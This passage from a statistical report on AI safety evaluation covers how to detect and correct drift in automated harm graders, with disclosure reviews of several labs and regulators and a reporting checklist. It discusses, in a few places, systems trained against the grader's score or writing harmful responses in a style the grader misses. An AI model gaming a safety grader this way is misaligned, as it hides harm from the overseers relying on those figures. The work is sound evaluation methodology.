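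The evaluator can run the more powerful test, which measures the share of harm among unflagged responses, on ordinary random ratings, because about 1,010 of them contain the 940 unflagged responses it needs. At 200 ratings a week, this test would detect the change in five weeks, while the mean residual would take more than a year. A fall in specificity shows up among flagged responses. If specificity dropped from 96% to 94%, the harmful share of flagged responses would fall from 51% to 41%, and about 190 ratings of flagged responses would be enough to detect that.

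These figures treat the baselines as known, which makes the tests that use new ratings look better than they are. The 1.1% comes from only 10 harmful responses among 922, and allowing for the uncertainty in that rate would raise the figure of 940 to several thousand. For the mean residual, the standard error of the old average alone is 0.54 points, which is larger than the shift. With only 1,000 old ratings, no number of new ones would detect the shift reliably. Anchors don't have this problem, because the evaluator compares the grader's earlier and later verdicts on the same responses.

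Graded scores can reduce the number of human ratings needed to find missed harm. In the earlier table of score bands, 6 of the 10 harmful responses the grader missed scored between 0.1 and 0.5, where 6.5% of responses were harmful. If that percentage doubled, about 140 human ratings in the band would usually be enough to detect the increase. But this only works if the grader gives intermediate scores to the harmful responses it misses. A system trained against the grader may produce harmful responses with very low scores, so people also have to rate responses from the lowest band.

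If the fall in sensitivity comes from the system's new style, the 36 re-scorings don't help, and only new human ratings can detect the fall, however many that takes.

### From the observed pattern to the likely cause

The evaluator should start with the quickest check, re-scoring the anchors, which takes minutes, and then check whether raters still give the same ratings to the old responses hidden in their recent batches. If neither the anchor scores nor these ratings have changed, the cause lies in the prompts or the system, and the shares of flagged and unflagged responses that are harmful help to narrow it down.

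The table applies this to the running example. It uses the sizes of change assumed earlier and adds two cases, one with a more lenient grader and one with a grader that no longer distinguishes harmful from harmless responses. The directions of the changes matter more than the exact figures, which will be uncertain in any real sample. Each case has a single cause, but a new model version can easily introduce several at once.

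A grader that becomes more lenient and a system that adopts a style the grader misses produce almost the same flag rate and shares of harm, so the evaluator can tell them apart only by using the anchors. The table offers no firm way to distinguish an accidental change of style from training on the grader's score. A very low share of harm among flagged responses suggests training, but the evaluator has to ask the developer which it was.

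| Flag rate | Harmful among flagged | Harmful among unflagged | Anchor verdicts | Repeated human ratings | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8% | 51% | 1.1% | Same | Same | No change |
| 10.1% | 63% | 1.8% | Same | Same | More harm of familiar kinds |
| 6.6% | 42% | 2.4% | Same | Same | System writes harmful responses in a style the grader misses |
| 9.2% | 43% | 1.1% | Same | Same | System's harmless responses attract more false flags |
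| 4.3% | 9% | 2.9% | Same | Same | Developer trained the system on the grader's score |
| 6.8% | 44% | 2.1% | Fewer harmful anchors flagged | Same | Grader has become more lenient |
| 12.1% | 37% | 0.6% | More anchors of both kinds flagged | Same | Grader has become stricter |
| Any | 5% | 5% | Harmful and harmless anchors flagged equally often | Same | Grader no longer distinguishes harm |
| 7.8% | 53% | 4.2% | Same | More responses rated harmful | Rubric or raters have changed |

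## Responding to an alarm and reporting the result

When a check on the link raises an alarm, the evaluator should stop quoting the corrected harm rate. The alarm may be false or the fault small, but nobody can tell until people have rated more responses. Meanwhile, the evaluator can avoid relying on the grader by publishing the estimate from the latest random sample of human ratings alone. With 200 ratings a week and a harm rate of 5%, the estimate's 95% interval extends about three percentage points to either side.

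### Estimating a new correction

The suspected cause determines which responses people should rate next. Suppose the anchor verdicts and the repeated human ratings haven't changed, but a new version of the system writes harmful responses in a style that the grader misreads, so sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 56%. The evaluator then needs new human ratings of that version's responses. Of 500 ratings, about 90 should go to flagged responses and 410 to unflagged ones. People would find harm in about 42% of the flagged responses and 2.4% of the unflagged ones. Weighting those shares by the size of each group (6.6% and 93.4% of all responses) gives a harm rate of 5.0%, with a standard error of 0.8 points. The Rogan-Gladen correction with the old error rates would have given 3.4%.

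A changed grader takes less work to deal with. The evaluator can run it on the existing human-rated responses and recalculate, if those responses are still representative of what the system produces. If the raters have become stricter, the evaluator has to decide what the rubric requires before anyone rates more responses, because new ratings would otherwise follow the stricter standard.

The ratings that set off the alarm are a poor basis for the new correction, because alarms tend to come in weeks when chance pushed the estimate up. Suppose the harm rate rises from 5% to 6%, each weekly estimate has a standard error of 1.2 points, and the evaluator acts on any estimate above 7.0%. The estimates that trigger an alarm will average 7.7%, even though the true rate is 6%. A sample drawn after the alarm doesn't have this bias.

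If the new sample fits the old correction closely enough to rule out an error that would matter, the evaluator can go back to using the old correction and record the alarm as probably false.

### Restating earlier rounds

Even a good test can take weeks to detect a change in the link, so the evaluator has to look for the change in the period before the alarm, starting with dated events such as a new system version or a grader update.

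The evaluator can score an old round again, and have people rate a sample of it now, only if the responses were stored. Nine countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom, and the European Union have published joint guidance on automated evaluations through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), recommends keeping the full logs of both the tested model and the grader, along with the model version, provider, code version and settings.

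Which rounds are in doubt depends on the cause:

- If a new system version broke the link, only that version's rounds need checking.
- If a provider updated the grader without notice, every system's rounds since the update need checking.
- If the rubric changed, the older figures are still right under the older rubric. The evaluator should label them with its version number and leave them alone.

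The evaluator should decide in advance how large an error calls for a restatement. A reasonable rule is to restate a figure if the new estimate falls outside the published interval or would have changed a decision. In the example above, the restatement would turn an apparent fall from 5.0% to 3.4% into no change. The evaluator should keep the old figure visible beside the new one, with the reason and the date.

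OpenAI keeps a dated change log at the top of its GPT-6 Astra card. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI recorded there that it had revised the model's HealthBench scores because of a misconfiguration. The entry doesn't give the old scores, so readers can't tell from the log how much they changed. OpenAI had also updated some of its alignment evaluations. It added a note to the main text and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix.

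### Changing the grader on purpose

Evaluators also replace graders deliberately, when a better one comes out or a provider withdraws the old one. They then need an overlap, in which both graders score the same responses. Fiedler points out that this requires no new human ratings, because the new grader can score responses people have already rated. Suppose the evaluator in the running example tries a new grader that catches more harm and raises fewer false alarms.

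| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses flagged, of 50 | 40 | 45 |
| Harmless responses flagged, of 950 | 38 | 19 |
| Flag rate in the human-rated sample | 7.8% | 6.4% |
| Flag rate in the other 20,000 | 8.0% | 6.5% |
| Corrected harm rate (PPI++) | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| 95% interval | 4.0–6.2% | 4.2–5.9% |

The raw flag rate drops by 1.5 points even though the system hasn't changed. Subtracting 1.5 points from the old series wouldn't make it comparable with the new one, because the gap depends on the harm rate. On a harmless system, the old grader would flag 4% and the new one 2%. At a harm rate of 20%, the new grader would flag slightly more than the old one, 19.6% against 19.2%.

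The two corrected figures estimate the same harm rate, so they should differ only by chance. If the graders make their mistakes independently, the difference has a standard error of about 0.5 points. A difference of more than 1 point would suggest a fault in the procedure, such as a human-rated sample that wasn't random or a grader run with different settings on the two sets of responses.

The evaluator should publish all of these figures for the overlap round, so that readers can follow the old series up to that round and the new series from it. The system being evaluated shouldn't change in the same round. If it must, both graders have to score both versions of the system, and people have to rate some responses from each version.

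OpenAI's card for ChatGPT agent shows what readers miss without an overlap between the old and new graders. OpenAI made the grader for a multilingual test of expert knowledge stricter and warned that its older deep research model would score around 3% lower in each language under the new grader, but it left that model's published scores unchanged. The warning is useful, but readers have to adjust the scores themselves using one rounded number.

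In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI lists scores for earlier models next to Astra's and cautions that scores in older cards are generally not comparable because graders, policies and datasets change. Rescoring the earlier models with the current grader makes the scores in the table comparable, but it doesn't correct the grader's errors, and models left out of the table can no longer be compared with the rest.

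### When to publish less

When the evaluator has fresh human ratings but a nearly useless grader, PPI++ mostly handles the problem automatically. Fiedler notes that the weight on the grader's scores shrinks towards zero as J does, so the estimate falls back on the human ratings. The evaluator should then call it a human-only estimate, since mentioning 20,000 grader scores would make it look better supported than it is.

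A ranking of two systems can still be valid when their harm rates are in doubt. If the raters have become stricter, both rates are too high compared with earlier rounds, but a paired comparison from the same raters may still show which system is safer. The evaluator can publish the ranking if the interval for the difference excludes zero, and should otherwise report a tie.

An estimated difference between two models can be far from the true one even when it puts the right model ahead. On Fiedler's biology questions, the raw verdicts and the shared correction both reversed the order of two models. PPI++ with separate reference labels for each model got the order right, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7, when the true lead was 4.8. Doubling the number of labels narrowed the interval to between 9.0 and 19.5 points, which still excluded the true lead.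 Those data could support little more than the order, and without any ratings for the individual systems, even the order is unreliable.

If there are no fresh human ratings and the grader may not be separating harmful from harmless responses, the evaluator should leave a gap in the series rather than publish a new figure or repeat last month's. On Gemma's biology answers, the interval for Mistral Large's J ran from −0.06 to 0.25, so the grader's verdicts may have carried no information.

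### What evaluators disclose now

Lee and colleagues observe that evaluations with automated graders typically report a single figure with no confidence interval. Published safety assessments from 2026 are somewhat better, but they give little information about the grader.

The sections on safe completions and jailbreaks in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card don't name a grader or its version, report its agreement with human raters, or describe any correction for its errors. They give 95% confidence intervals for refusals on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts but don't state whether the intervals account for the grader's errors. Intervals calculated in the usual way from the number of prompts would not.

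A grader's accuracy matters most when the measured rate is very small. In its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, which leaves 0.0466% that would not. If an automated grader did the scoring, one false flag per 2,000 harmless outputs would be enough to produce that share, even if every output complied. To show that a grader's false-flag rate is below even 0.01%, human raters would need to identify about 30,000 harmless outputs, and the grader would have to flag none of them.

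Anthropic discloses that a Claude grader scored Claude Opus 5's responses to politically opposed prompts. This disclosure at least alerts readers that the grader might favour its own model family.

Government testers leave out some of the same details. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested an open-weight model from a Chinese company in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The report gives the share of responses to malicious cyber and biology requests that "model graders" scored as fully compliant. Its safeguards section doesn't name the graders or their versions, report how often they agreed with people, or mention a correction. CAISI explains the error bars on its capability and agent-hijacking charts but describes none for the compliance charts.

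The cyber set has only 30 requests, so one wrong verdict changes the rate by more than three percentage points. CAISI also reports each model's result under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the highest of 30 rates tends to be inflated by false flags. CAISI avoided this for agent hijacking by choosing the best attack on a separate development set, but it doesn't mention doing so for the cyber requests. A second measure, the share of request-relevant keywords in each response, partly makes up for this by showing whether a "compliant" response had much content.

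AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades whole systems. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, it has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private test prompts per language, and a tuned ensemble of safety models scores the responses. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* describes the ensemble as having "acceptable accuracy", which is too vague for a reader to correct a reported rate for the ensemble's grading errors. MLCommons' technical paper does acknowledge evaluator uncertainty as a limitation.

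The ensemble's error rates matter because MLCommons requires fewer than 0.1% violating responses for its top grade, "Excellent", which is fewer than 12 in 12,000. Without a correction, an ensemble with a specificity of 99.9% would flag an average of 12 in 12,000 responses from a completely harmless system.

To be rated "Very Good", a system must produce less than half as many violating responses as a reference system. If the grader misses the same share of harm in both systems, the misses cancel out of that ratio, but false flags still distort it. With the grader in the running example, a system with a 2% harm rate would get 71% as many flags as a reference system with a 5% harm rate, although its true rate is only 40% of the reference rate.

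Official guidance is improving, but it mostly concerns tests of capability. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, and one of the draft's three parts covers analysing and reporting results. A separate NIST publication, AI 800-3, proposes statistical models that often measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. NIST illustrates them with 22 AI models on three benchmarks that have answer keys and don't require a grader to judge harm.

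The International Network's joint guidance, which builds on the NIST draft, goes furthest. It advises evaluators to validate graders against human judgements on a representative sample, use the same grader for every system they compare, and consider prediction-powered inference. UK AISI, whose government belongs to the network, also wants evaluators to assess a grader's reliability for the specific task. The network asks for standard errors or intervals but doesn't specify that they must include the grader's error. Its guidance also excludes the evaluations that most need it: safeguard testing, even automated tests of refusals, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.

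### Whether to publish the error rates

If an evaluator publishes the four counts from the human-rated sample and the flag rate among the unrated responses, readers can redo the correction and see whether the estimate depends on five harmful responses or fifty. The usual objections are that publishing these figures costs too much, exposes sensitive test items and helps people who would optimise against the grader.

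Publishing the counts takes almost no work once they exist, but collecting them takes a lot for an evaluator with many separate rates. Anthropic's 16 policy areas and seven languages make 112 combinations, and 1,000 ratings for each would take over 3,700 hours at two minutes per rating. A sensible compromise is to measure error rates for the overall figure and the few areas that matter most, and to mark the remaining rates as uncorrected.

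The objection about sensitive items is weaker. CAISI has good reason to keep its biology questions private, but a table of four counts doesn't reveal any of them. Attackers might be able to use counts for a very narrow topic to find where a system's defences are weak. In that case, the evaluator can publish pooled counts and give the details to an outside auditor.

Optimisation is a more serious worry, because training against a grader can make its scores meaningless. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) reports that MLCommons gives no tested model advance access to the evaluation prompts or the evaluator model. The risk of optimisation is a good reason to withhold the grader's weights, its prompt and examples of harm it missed. But reporting that a grader has a sensitivity of 80% doesn't show developers which fifth of the harm it misses.

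Keeping the grader secret also does little when a laboratory tests its own system, because the laboratory already has the grader and has the strongest reason to optimise against it. Keeping one grader out of training would help more. OpenAI does something similar with attackers, taking half of its fixed jailbreak prompts from an attacker model that it didn't use to generate training data. People would still have to rate unflagged responses, in case the held-out grader shares weaknesses with the one used in training.

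On balance, evaluators should publish the grader's name, version and overall error counts by default. The good reasons for secrecy apply to prompts, model access and examples.

### A checklist and a model statement

This checklist builds on one that Fiedler proposes for reports based on automated graders, with additions for repeated rounds. The report should give:

1. The system version, the set of prompts, the rubric version and who the raters were.
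2. The grader's name, version and threshold, and the date it ran.
3. How many responses the grader scored, how many people rated, and how the evaluator chose them.
4. The raw flag rate and the four counts from the human-rated sample.
5. The corrected rate, the method, and an interval with the sources of error it includes.
6. For comparisons, whether each system has its own human ratings, and an interval for the difference.
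7. The date and result of the last link check.
8. Any change of grader, rubric or raters since the last round, with the overlap figures and any restated results.

For the running example, with an invented grader version, link check and dates, the statement could read:

> We estimate that people would rate 5.1% of System A's responses to this prompt set harmful under rubric version 2 (95% interval 4.0% to 6.2%). Grader version 3.1 scored 21,000 responses in September 2026, and people rated a random sample of 1,000 of them. We combined the grader's scores with the human ratings using PPI++. The interval covers sampling error and uncertainty in the grader's error rates, but not mistakes by the raters. The grader flagged 8.0% of all responses. In the human-rated sample, it flagged 40 of 50 harmful responses and 38 of 950 harmless ones. At the last link check, on 28 September 2026, its verdicts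 on the anchor set had not changed beyond their usual variation. In 200 fresh human ratings, the mean residual was 0.4 points (95% interval −2.0 to 2.8). The grader, rubric and raters are the same as in the previous round.
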